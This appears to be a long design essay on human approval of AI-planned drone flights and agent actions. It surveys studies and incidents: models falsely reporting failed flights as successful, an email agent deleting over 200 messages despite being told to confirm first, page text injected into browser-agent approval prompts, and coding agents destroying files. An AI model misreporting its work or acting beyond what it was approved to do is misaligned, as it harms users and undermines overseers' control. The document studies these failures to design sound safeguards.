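For a drone, the preview panel shows much of the predicted result on a map. The map should show the whole route, including the return, along with the destination, the geofence and any nearby place with a similar name. A close-up of the north gate can look right even when the drone will fly over a public road to reach it. The software should draw the route from the waypoints it is about to send, so that a mistake in the waypoints appears on the map.

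The panel must state what height is measured from. If the drone flies 40 m above its dock and the ground at the gate is 12 m higher than the dock, it will pass only 28 m above the ground there. The panel should give the smallest clearance along the route and where it occurs. It should also name the terrain data, which can be wrong and will probably not include a crane that arrived last week. DJI warns that FlightHub 2 calculates height above ground from a global elevation model that may be inaccurate, and that the figure does not replace obstacle avoidance.

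A battery reading of 71% does not show whether the drone can get home. The useful figure is the margin:

margin = charge now − predicted use until landing − reserve

If drone 2 has 71% battery and the flight will use 15 points, it will land with 56%, which is 31 points above the site's 25% reserve. The prediction should account for wind, since a drone that flies out with a tailwind has to come back against it.

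People and other aircraft are harder to show because the system may not detect them. A picture from the dock's camera can reveal a technician beside the propellers only if it is recent, so the panel should show its age. FlightHub 2 can display aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B, which many crewed aircraft carry, or Remote ID, the equivalent for drones. In its April announcement, DJI also offered a link to Safesky, which has data on light aircraft and drones that do not use ADS-B. An empty map might mean clear airspace, a broken receiver, or a paraglider with no transmitter, so "No aircraft detected by ADS-B or Remote ID" is more accurate than "Airspace clear".

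For a repeated flight, the panel can show what differs from the last plan the operator approved. Someone who sends drone 2 to the north gate every afternoon is unlikely to reread every value, and a line such as "Height: 40 m, previously 50 m" points out the one that changed. The comparison has to cover conditions as well as commands, because the same route is riskier in a stronger wind. The panel should still show the full plan when nothing has changed, since the earlier approval may have been a mistake.

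### Two drone designs

DJI's launch announcement for Copilot did not describe an approval step, but *AI Drone Operations with DJI FlightHub 2 Copilot*, a guide from the reseller gnss.ae, does. According to the guide, Copilot looks for a requested destination among the points marked in the project, then on external maps, and shows its choice so the operator can confirm or move it. Before takeoff or any autonomous movement, the operator sees a mission summary with the destination, planned altitude and intended actions, and must approve it before the mission begins. Confirming the location first is sensible because the operator can correct a wrong destination before the software plans a route to it.

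In August 2026, DJI extended Copilot to generate whole routes from a sentence, a marked area or points on the map. According to the announcement, an operator must manually review eight items before such a route runs. These include takeoff and landing locations, airspace restrictions, obstacles at the flight altitude, mission parameters, range and battery, weather, and monitoring of the flight.

This list covers much more than the mission summary in the reseller's guide, which mentions neither battery nor weather. But requiring the operator to review eight items helps only as much as the information the panel provides about them. A panel that shows each item's current value and source comes closer to the ledger. If the operator only ticks eight headings and has to look up the battery forecast on another page, the review resembles the plain prompt with extra taps. DJI did not specify in its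 announcement which kind of panel the operator sees.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows the operator more. It plans a joint mission for three drones, one to map obstacles, one to search for survivors and one to relay communications. The operator sees a short plain-language summary and can also open the model's reasoning and inspect the code that will run. If the operator rejects the plan and gives a reason, the model writes a new plan. Once the operator confirms, the system passes the code directly to the drones or the simulator.

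Passing the approved code straight on can prevent new errors after approval, but if the operator overlooked an error already in the plan, the drones will still carry it out. The arrangement therefore leaves some risk, although Ji and colleagues describe it as "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution".

Operator confirmation greatly improved the success rate in their own experiment, but some missions still failed. Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each ran ten simulated disaster scenarios with every method, for a total of 100 trials per method. Missions succeeded in 94% of trials when operators confirmed the plan, 87% when they wrote the code by hand, and 62% when the system ran its first plan unreviewed. Ji and colleagues do not give the causes of the six failures that followed confirmation, and some may not have been the model's fault.

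It is also unclear how much of the 32-point gain came from reading the panel. Half of the failures without confirmation involved drones flying into zones of strong wind, which appeared at random places after the first minute, so no preview at launch could have shown them. In the paper's example of useful feedback, an operator receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest quadrant, which adds information the model lacked. The experiment did not test the summary, the reasoning and the code separately, or show whether anyone read the code. The effect on workload is uncertain too, because the results table gives a lower workload score with confirmation (28.3) than without (42.8), but the text describes this as an increase.

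### A warning screen that failed

Banks have used confirmation screens for much longer than drone operators have, and one failure shows that a screen can display the crucial number without stopping the error. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. The order system created a basket of 349 share orders worth US$444 billion.

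The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode them without reading to the end. The warning that should have shown the basket's total value showed only a note that market data were missing. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which the trader could not override. Those blocks removed US$248 billion of orders.

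One more box appeared, titled "Final Trade Confirmation". It showed the value of the remaining orders as about US$196 billion, roughly 3,400 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked OK. The bank sold US$1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. The bank lost US$48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

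The 711-line pop-up is the most obvious fault, and the PRA criticizes how easily traders could click through it. The field that showed −58,000,000 may offer a more useful lesson for drone software. A missing battery forecast or terrain height should appear as missing, never as a default value that looks normal.

The last box had the right total, but the order system had no separate record of the trader's intention to compare it with. An AI assistant has such a record because the operator typed or spoke a request. If the operator asks for a flight at 40 m and the command contains 400 m, the software can show the two figures side by side, or refuse the command because it exceeds the site's height limit.

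The FCA concludes that a hard limit that refused any basket above a set total value would have prevented the Citigroup incident. The bank's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013.

### Two panels for the north gate

The two panels below are invented, and both describe the same flight by drone 2. In the first, the operator sees this:

> North perimeter inspection
>
> I have planned a safe and efficient route to the gate. I checked the drone's status, selected the best aircraft and optimized the altitude.
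>
> AI confidence: 94%. Battery: 71%. Airspace: OK.
>
> 14 advisories (3 shown)
>
> Cancel / OK

This panel is short and reassuring, but it gives the operator almost nothing to check. It shows a title the assistant wrote instead of the operator's words, and its text describes a reasonable process rather than a result. It also hides 11 advisories, one of which might be that nobody has looked at the dock since morning.

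The better version sets the request against the flight:

| Part of the panel | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Your request | "Check the north gate", typed at 14:02 |
| What will happen | Drone 2 takes off, flies 620 m to the north gate, takes three photos, returns and lands. The flight lasts about 6 minutes. |
| Check before launch | The dock camera's last picture is 9 minutes old. Someone may be near the propellers. (Take a new picture) |
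| Map | The route out and back, with the dock, both gates, the road and the geofence labelled |
| Chosen by the assistant | Drone 2, a height of 40 m, three photos |
| Changed since yesterday's flight | Height: 40 m, previously 50 m. Wind: 7 m/s, previously 3 m/s. |
| Height | 40 m above the dock. The smallest clearance is 28 m above the ground, at the gate. The terrain data date from 2024 and leave out newer structures. |
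| Battery | 71% now and 56% on landing, which is 31 points above the reserve. The forecast includes the wind. |
| Other aircraft | None detected by ADS-B or Remote ID at 14:02. Aircraft without a transmitter do not appear. |
| Exact commands | Arm, take off, fly to waypoint, turn camera, take photos, return, land (Open to see all values) |
| Buttons | Do not launch / Change the plan / Launch drone 2 to the north gate |

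The order matters because many people will not read the whole panel. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of software agents as spot-checking and rough judgement. Operators may do the same, so the request, the result and the one unresolved problem come first, next to the map. The panel does not list the 13 passed checks, because they would make it easy to miss that the picture of the dock is old. The exact commands stay available for anyone who wants to see where a figure came from.

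If the assistant had mistaken the south gate for the north gate, the first panel would look the same, because its text doesn't specify which gate the drone will visit. The second would show the words "north gate" beside a route that runs south. A new mast at the north gate would be harder to catch, because even the second panel's map would not show it. That panel includes a note that the terrain data leave out newer structures, but the operator would still have to know about the mast or look through a camera before launching.

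## Taking the approval and making it hold

The better panel for the north gate ends with a button labelled "Launch drone 2 to the north gate". The designer must still decide what gesture the operator makes on that button and how the software carries the operator's decision to the drone without losing or altering it. Drone makers have largely settled the gesture, but approvals have failed on the way to the drone.

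### Confirmation gestures

Ground control stations rarely let a single tap start a flight. In version 5.0 of QGroundControl, a ground control station for drones that use MAVLink, an operator who presses Takeoff must then drag a slider or hold down the spacebar to confirm. QGroundControl's *Fly View* describes the same slider for landing, returning, pausing and starting a mission. In the development version, the operator instead holds down a button until the software accepts the action. QGroundControl's *Fly Tools* says this is meant to prevent accidental activation. Changing flight mode now requires a hold too, according to QGroundControl's *What's New*.

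DJI also moved from sliding to holding. In *Auto Takeoff and Auto Landing*, from the manual for DJI's older Mavic Pro, the pilot slides an icon to take off. In *Auto Takeoff/Auto Return to Home*, from the Inspire 3 manual, the pilot taps an icon and then presses and holds a button. Neither company's documentation explains the change. Auterion Mission Control, another ground control station, requires confirmation of every quick action. Auterion's *Quick actions sidebar* also describes a simpler protection. The software hides or disables any button that makes no sense in the vehicle's current state, so a pilot can't press Takeoff by mistake in mid-air.

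Sliding and holding both protect against a stray touch, and the pilot can abandon either gesture halfway. Qt, the software toolkit used for QGroundControl's screens, offers a hold-down button with a progress indicator. According to Qt's *DelayButton QML Type*, the delay is meant to prevent accidental presses.

These gestures suit a pilot who has chosen a command and might touch the wrong part of the screen. When an AI assistant has chosen the command, the operator is more likely to misunderstand what the command will do than to touch the wrong place. An operator who thinks drone 2 is going to the north gate will still hold the button if the route runs to the south gate. One gesture can also approve more than it used to. DJI's automatic takeoff ends in a hover about 1.2 m above the ground, where the pilot can still reconsider, whereas one hold at the solar farm starts seven commands, including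 a climb to 40 m and a flight of 620 m.

| Gesture | Error it prevents | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | A command that runs before anyone has responded | A stray touch, or a second tap meant for the previous screen |
| Slide | A stray touch | A wrong belief about the command |
| Press and hold | A stray touch | A wrong belief about the command |
| Typed confirmation | A wrong belief about the detail the operator types | A wrong belief about anything else |
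| Second person | One person's slip or misreading | A mistake that both people share |

The manuals report no error rates, so the table rests on reasoning and not on measurements.

Typing a confirmation helps only if the text shows what the operator intends. An operator can type "CONFIRM" without reading the plan, or copy "south gate" from the panel without noticing the mistake. The software can check the plan better by asking which gate the operator means before it shows its own answer, then comparing the reply with the waypoint. If the last box in the Citigroup case had asked for the total instead of showing it, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have stopped the order.

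A second person can also catch a wrong belief, but only if they have a separate source of information. A colleague reading the same panel will probably make the same mistake about the gate, but one standing beside the dock can see whether a technician is near the propellers. This requires two people to be available. At the solar farm, a hold would be enough for the high tier, and critical commands could also require the operator to type the drone's number from memory.

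### Tying the approval to one command

Suppose the operator takes a new picture of the dock, sees that nobody is there, and holds the button down at 14:04. The software now has to make sure that only the approved command can run under that approval. The record of the approval might contain the following, with invented limits.

| Part of the approval | Value | The software refuses to send the plan if |
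|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Drone 2 | The plan is about to go to another drone. |
| Commands | Seven steps, with every coordinate, height and photo count | Any value has changed. |
| Conditions | Drone in its dock, dock clear, wind below 10 m/s, predicted charge on landing above 25% | A fresh reading falls outside the limits. |
| Expiry | 14:06 | That time has passed. |
| Uses | One | The plan has already gone out. |

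The record must store the actual values in each command, such as coordinates, rather than names. If it contained only "north gate" and a colleague moved that marker on the map after the approval, the drone would fly to a place nobody had approved.

Software can detect a changed value with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if any of the data change. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate for software agents that works this way. The gate first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that two requests with the same content in a different order produce the same hash. It then issues an approval that is valid only for that hash, for a limited time, under the current version of the rules. Fatmi, who develops the product, reports that all 10,000 attempts to use an old approval for a different action failed, as did all 50,000 attempts to run an action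 under outdated rules. The whole decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds, too short for the operator to notice.

Faramesh also ties each approval to a hash of the system's state. This wouldn't work unchanged on a drone, because its battery level and position estimate change every second, and requiring an exact match would cancel every approval before the drone could act on it. The record therefore needs an acceptable range for each condition.

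The software has to read those conditions again immediately before it sends the plan. At 14:05 the wind may be stronger, or a technician may have walked up to the dock. *SAUCF* (Shah, Aggarwal and Saraswat, 2025) describes a system that follows this pattern when it turns a farmer's spoken request into a survey flight. The operator reviews the route on a map and must confirm it before the drone arms. The software checks the battery, the satellite fix and the payload before takeoff, then checks telemetry at every waypoint and abandons the mission if the battery is down to 30%.

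The prompt can be out of date too. QGroundControl waits one second before displaying a confirmation prompt, unless another part of the program overrides the delay. According to a comment in the prompt's source code, *GuidedActionConfirm.qml*, the delay lets other changes settle so that only the final state appears. The same code lets the rest of the program withdraw a prompt that is already on the screen, which a drone assistant could use when the conditions behind a proposal no longer hold.

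Expiry limits how much can change between the decision and the flight. How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it change, so one that relies on a picture of the dock might last two minutes and one for erasing old logs an hour. Ordinary software has to time the expiry, because a language model can wait only by making more calls, and the wait lasts as long as those calls take. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked language models to hold a simulated drone in the air for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that time. A prompt that nobody answers should also expire and count as a refusal, unless the designer has deliberately chosen management by exception.

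Networks and programs often resend messages when they get no reply, so the system has to make sure that an approved plan runs only once. Fatmi's gate received a million copies of one request from 64 parallel processes and never ran the action twice. A drone that receives "descend by 10 m" twice goes down 20 m, while a repeated "descend to 30 m" does no harm. An assistant should therefore turn relative commands into absolute ones before it asks for approval, which also makes the panel easier to check.

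If the link fails before the software has sent the plan, the plan should not go out when the link returns, because the operator approved a flight for 14:04. Fatmi's gate denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests of a timeout or an emergency shutdown. A failure just after sending is harder to handle because the operator doesn't know whether drone 2 received the plan, so the software should check the telemetry before it tries again. If drone 2 has already taken off, the link failsafe in its autopilot controls what happens next, and the approval step no longer has any effect.

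### Pauses and cancellations that did not hold

Many developers leave these steps to an agent framework, a library that runs the agent and provides functions for approval, cancellation and timeouts. The names of these functions suggest that nothing happens while the agent waits. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether this is true of six widely used frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

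Khan set out four rules for software that pauses for approval. No action that needs permission runs during the pause, a rejected action never runs, an approved action runs at most once, and nothing more takes effect after the software reports a cancellation or timeout. The basic tests used small fixed programs with no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

None of the six kept all four rules. Five of them can ask for approval before an action (CrewAI asks for feedback afterwards). In all five, a parallel action ran while the agent waited for the answer, and it finished before the person could reject the plan. For example, the solar-farm assistant might propose in one step to launch drone 2 and email yesterday's photos to a contractor. The operator sees the launch request, notices that the whole plan is for another site, and rejects it, but the photos have already been sent.

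In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph programs, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request ran during the pause for approval. None of the 694 actions that came in a later step or depended on the approval did. A faster reviewer could not have prevented this, because the parallel actions finished before the program could accept an answer.

The frameworks varied more on the other rules. After an approval, both versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step and repeated whatever it had already done, while three other frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it. In all six, at least some actions took effect after the program had reported a cancellation. Khan does not call these results bugs, since some may be deliberate design choices.

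It is unclear how often this would matter in practice. On ten tasks that Khan wrote to create the opportunity, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, proposed a sensitive action in parallel with another one in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. With live models driving the unmodified frameworks, actions escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. That is somewhat reassuring, but it means the safety of the approval button depends on the model making changes one at a time, which the next model may not do.

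Khan's remedy is a gate, a separate program that must admit each action before it runs. It holds actions until someone decides, cancels rejected ones, ignores repeats and refuses anything that arrives after a cancellation. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per action, but it works only if every action passes through it. On a drone system, the ground control station is a natural place for the gate because flight commands have to go through it. Emails, file deletions and commands from a second ground control station do not, so each needs its own gate or a route through the same one. The gate must also let recovery commands through while other actions wait.

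### A confirmation that went to the model

Ramos Silva and Burke ran the largest drone experiment on this question with their 98-tool server, DroneServer. Eleven models from four providers flew eight missions five times each on two simulated autopilots. Several smaller sets, including 27 flights by real quadcopters in netted cages, bring the total to 1,037 scored trials.

The missions ranged from taking off and landing to flying a 60 m square and uploading a complete flight plan. One was an order to fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the geofence, and another contained a planted instruction. The researchers judged every trial from telemetry, server logs and recorded radio messages, none of which the model could write to. On the six routine missions, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of their trials with ArduPilot, and seven did with PX4. When the researchers also required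 the ten-second hover, those numbers fell to one with ArduPilot and three with PX4.

The server's fixed checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each command. If a check broke down, the server blocked the command. The confirmation code for destructive commands had most of the properties in the approval record above. It expired quickly and worked only for the same client, command and arguments.

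The code went to the model rather than to a person, so it did not restrain a manipulated model. The geofence, however, held in all 62 trials that tested it.

The geofence compares a position with a boundary, and nothing the model writes can change either one. The code shows only that the model will repeat its command, which it will usually do even if it has misunderstood the operator or followed the wrong instruction. The approver must therefore be independent of the model that proposes the command. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a second step on a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, though they have not built one.

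The geofence result also has limits. The fence is two-dimensional, the researchers wrote and ran all the tests, and commands sent by other programs bypass the server. For comparison, when models flew the same out-of-zone mission through an older drone server with no geofence, the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

A person's approval is an independent check on an agent only if the person's information is also independent of the agent. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that use a web browser. Text that an attacker puts on a web page can get into the model's summary and then into the approval prompt, so that the user approves one action and the browser performs another. The card takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own frame,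 where the page can't alter it, and its default answer is no. Before submitting the form, the browser checks that the action still matches the card.

In 24 test scenarios with several models, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card and never with it. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. Irshad and colleagues simulated the user, so the result shows that the card gives the approver the right facts, but not how many people would act on them.

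For the solar farm, the approval should go straight from the panel to the ground control station. If the operator instead approves by typing "yes" in the chat, the model reads the reply and relays it to the software, so the model is passing on the permission for its own proposal.

### The deleted inbox

In a well-known case from 2026, the approval step existed only as an instruction to the agent. On 23 February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an open-source agent called OpenClaw had started deleting Yue's email despite being told to "confirm before acting". Willison (2026) reproduces the post and describes its screenshot, in which Yue asks the agent what is going on and it continues to run deletion commands, one of which carries the comment "Nuclear option". Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working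 on.

According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 messages.

The cause is uncertain. In *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera*, Samer attributes the deletion to compaction, in which an agent shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text its model can read at once. On this account, the larger inbox made the conversation too long, and the shortened version no longer contained the instruction. That would explain why the weeks of testing went well, but Samer's post gives no evidence and links to a company that sells OpenClaw hosting.

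Whatever the cause, the inbox's only protection was an instruction that the model was supposed to retain and follow. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. An enforced version would let the agent read messages and draw up a list, but only a separate program could delete messages, and only after Yue had approved the list. It would then not affect the inbox if the agent lost the instruction.

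A drone operator who types "plan the flight but don't launch until I say so" relies on the same kind of sentence. Even if the instruction works every time on a simulator and for weeks at the site, the assistant should not be able to launch a drone without an approval record from the panel.

### Limits on approved commands

A person can approve the wrong thing even when every part of the approval step works. In Yan's study, 113 people supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that had set standing rules, 148 of these unrequested actions ran. Participants had approved 133 of them when prompted, even though they had the task in front of them, and the other 15 had run automatically. The actions were things like sending messages and making purchases, not dangerous manoeuvres.

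*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* lists limited visibility, loss of spatial awareness, distraction and recklessness as further causes of mistakes by drone operators. Any of these can make a drone hit the ground, another drone or the operator. The proposed system tightly limits commands that come directly from a person. "Go right" moves the drone at most 1 m and "go up" at most half a metre, and in the paper's example the drone must stay within 5 m of an anchor point. The software predicts the drone's path and checks its clearance from terrain and other drones, its speed, and the system's confidence in its interpretation of the command. The software shortens an unsafe path until it is safe, or refuses it.

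A fixed geofence is still necessary because the anchor point moves each time the drone receives a new command. An operator who asks for "right" ten times can take the drone 10 m from where it started without breaking the 5 m limit.

Shortening a command also conflicts with tying the approval to exact values. The conflict hardly matters for a nudge of 1 m, since an operator who sees the drone stop early can nudge it again. But if the software lowers the approved height of a planned flight from 40 m to 30 m to stay under a new ceiling, the drone flies a route that nobody has reviewed, perhaps closer to a power line. When an approved plan fails a check, the software should refuse it, give the reason, and present the altered plan for approval.

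A clear refusal also helps the assistant. In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated trials, the server rejected at least one command in 27 routine flights, and the models still completed 22 of those flights. With each refusal, the server gave the rule behind it and suggested a remedy.

### Feedback after approval

Once the plan has been sent, the operator needs to know what the drone is doing, and the assistant's account is unreliable. In Ramos Silva and Burke's study, models reported 62 failed flights as successes. After one of these flights, the model reported that the mission was complete and, in the same message, gave the drone's position as 1,209 m from its launch point.

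In the same study, 913 flights succeeded. Even if the models correctly reported every one of those, about one success report in 16 was false. The rate would differ for other missions, but at this rate an operator who flies several missions a day would be misled within a week or so. Most of the reports are still right, so checking them soon feels pointless.

The most common kind of failure, which affected 20 flights, occurred partly because the server sent "success" messages too early and the model then sent its next command too soon. Ramos Silva and Burke propose fixing this by adding a timestamp to every telemetry reply and giving the model a timed wait function. Each message on the operator's screen should also correspond to something the software has measured.

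| What the screen shows | What must be true first |
|---|---|
| Approved at 14:04, not yet sent | The ground control station has a valid approval record. |
| Sent to drone 2 | The plan has left the ground control station. |
| Accepted by drone 2, still in its dock | The autopilot has replied, and the altitude has not changed. |
| Climbing, 12 m of 40 m | An altitude reading less than two seconds old shows 12 m. |
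| At the north gate, 40 m | Position and height have stayed close to the target for several seconds. |
| No data for 8 s. Last known height: 31 m | The telemetry has stopped. |
| Landed, motors off | The autopilot reports that the drone is on the ground and disarmed. |

The assistant can still summarize the flight, but its summary should appear below these lines, under its own label. If the assistant reports that the inspection is complete while the telemetry shows drone 2 hovering at the gate, the operator can see the contradiction immediately.

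The same rule applies when the operator presses Stop. Khan found that software could report an action as cancelled when it was still going to take effect. The screen should therefore show "Stop sent" first, and change to "Stopped, hovering at 26 m" only when new readings show that the drone is no longer moving.

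## How often people can be asked before they stop reading

A sound approval record is of little use if the operator pressed the button without reading the panel. The flight to the north gate has seven commands, so an operator who flew it eight times a day would answer 56 prompts if the assistant asked about each command. The best evidence on how people handle that many prompts comes from software agents, especially coding agents, which ask developers for permission to run commands on their computers.

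### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

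Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through its AI reviewer, a classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to calculate how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | AI reviewer blocked it | AI reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

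If each command had needed approval from both, 943 would have failed to run, only six more than with the AI reviewer alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also did not report whether it randomized the position of the planted command.

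For a designer, the 17% is more worrying than the decline, because it means about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Asking less often might raise an operator's rejection rate from 5% back to 17%, but that is still far too low to rely on.

The 13.6% figure is not a reliable general measure of human attention. Anthropic published the result while announcing that its AI reviewer would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. It did not list the commands, which makes it hard to judge how obvious the danger was. The testers were also working outside their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

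Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people read every prompt or everyone reads only some of them. It also measured only missed dangers, not how many harmless commands either side would have stopped, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

People did much better in two experiments described earlier, where bad proposals were common.

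| Experiment | Bad proposals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks, the participants and the meaning of "bad" all differed, so the table does not prove that rarity caused the low figure. But people plausibly read more carefully when they keep finding problems. A drone operator who sees one wrong plan in three months is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

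### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single prompts by reflex and read plans more carefully. If that is right, a drone assistant should ask for approval of the whole flight rather than each command.

The two percentages don't show how closely users read. If 3% of commands were bad, users who caught every one would still approve 97%. The test with a planted command makes that unlikely for single prompts, but Anthropic did not report a similar test with faulty plans. Users might reject 39% of plans because they read them closely, or because 39% need changing.

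A survey of 203 developers gives some support to the second explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked them why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A plan exposes the first two problems directly, but a single command often looks reasonable even when the agent has misunderstood the task. Rejecting a plan may also be an ordinary way to revise it before any work is wasted.

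Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, it is better to ask people to confirm the plan than individual commands, because the plan contains more that a person can recognize as wrong. An operator at the solar farm can see that a route leads to the south gate, but the command to arm drone 2 looks the same whichever gate the drone will fly to.

### How people say they read prompts

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check the file named in the request, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The answers overlap because people use different habits at different times. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast assistant when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

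A third of the respondents also said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is higher, since people are reporting their own lapses. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. People seem to save their attention for prompts that look unusual, which helps only if a dangerous prompt looks different from a routine one.

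Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). Heavy users may both hear more of these stories and approve more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

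The 65 respondents who work on safety-critical systems are the most similar to drone operators, and they reported approving without close review more often than other respondents for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports about coding, not flying, but they are still evidence against assuming that high stakes will make people read prompts carefully.

### Habituation

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents. Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly, and it can happen even when a person isn't tired. Salerno and colleagues cite 2018 work in which Vance and colleagues used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to track how people stop paying attention to security warnings. Earlier studies of Android phones found that many users paid little attention to permission requests and did not understand them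 well.

Habituation may also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

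The simplest objection is that the agents got better. All four main agents in the data received updates during the period, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they found that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is hard to explain by better agents alone. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Habituation and well-founded trust are both plausible explanations, and they probably occur together.

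For the solar farm, the difference matters less than it might seem. An operator who has approved 200 good flights to the north gate has good reason to expect the next one to be good. The same record gives the operator less reason to read the panel, which can lead to a missed error.

### When users turn the prompts off

People who find prompts tiresome often remove them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid them: running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, or setting an option that skips every permission prompt. According to Anthropic's August figures, about 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Many users have also written rules that let any Python program run, which permits almost anything.

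In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. Inadequate user review was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. A few reports fall into both groups.

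The 31 uninformative prompts include commands such as "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command permits whatever the script contains, and an attentive reader would learn little more from the prompt than a careless one. Fixing this requires improving the panel rather than reducing the number of prompts.

In another case, delete protection in the coding tool Cursor stopped its agent from clearing up duplicate files. The only convenient way around this was to turn the protection off completely, so the user did, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among reported losses where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% were permanent.

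These counts can't show how much auto-approval raises the risk, because people post about disasters, not about sessions in which nothing went wrong, and nobody knows what share of all sessions ran without prompts. Users were also only one of several causes. The model contributed to the incidents in 168 of the reports, and the software around it in 218. The reports do show that users may turn off prompts entirely when a system shows too many.

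Turning off prompts is not always careless. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run without approving each step, but they supervise it as it works and interrupt it more often. This can suit coding, where a mistake may sit harmlessly in a file for ten minutes, but a drone operator has to notice a wrong turn before the aircraft reaches the fence.

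### Whether asking less is enough

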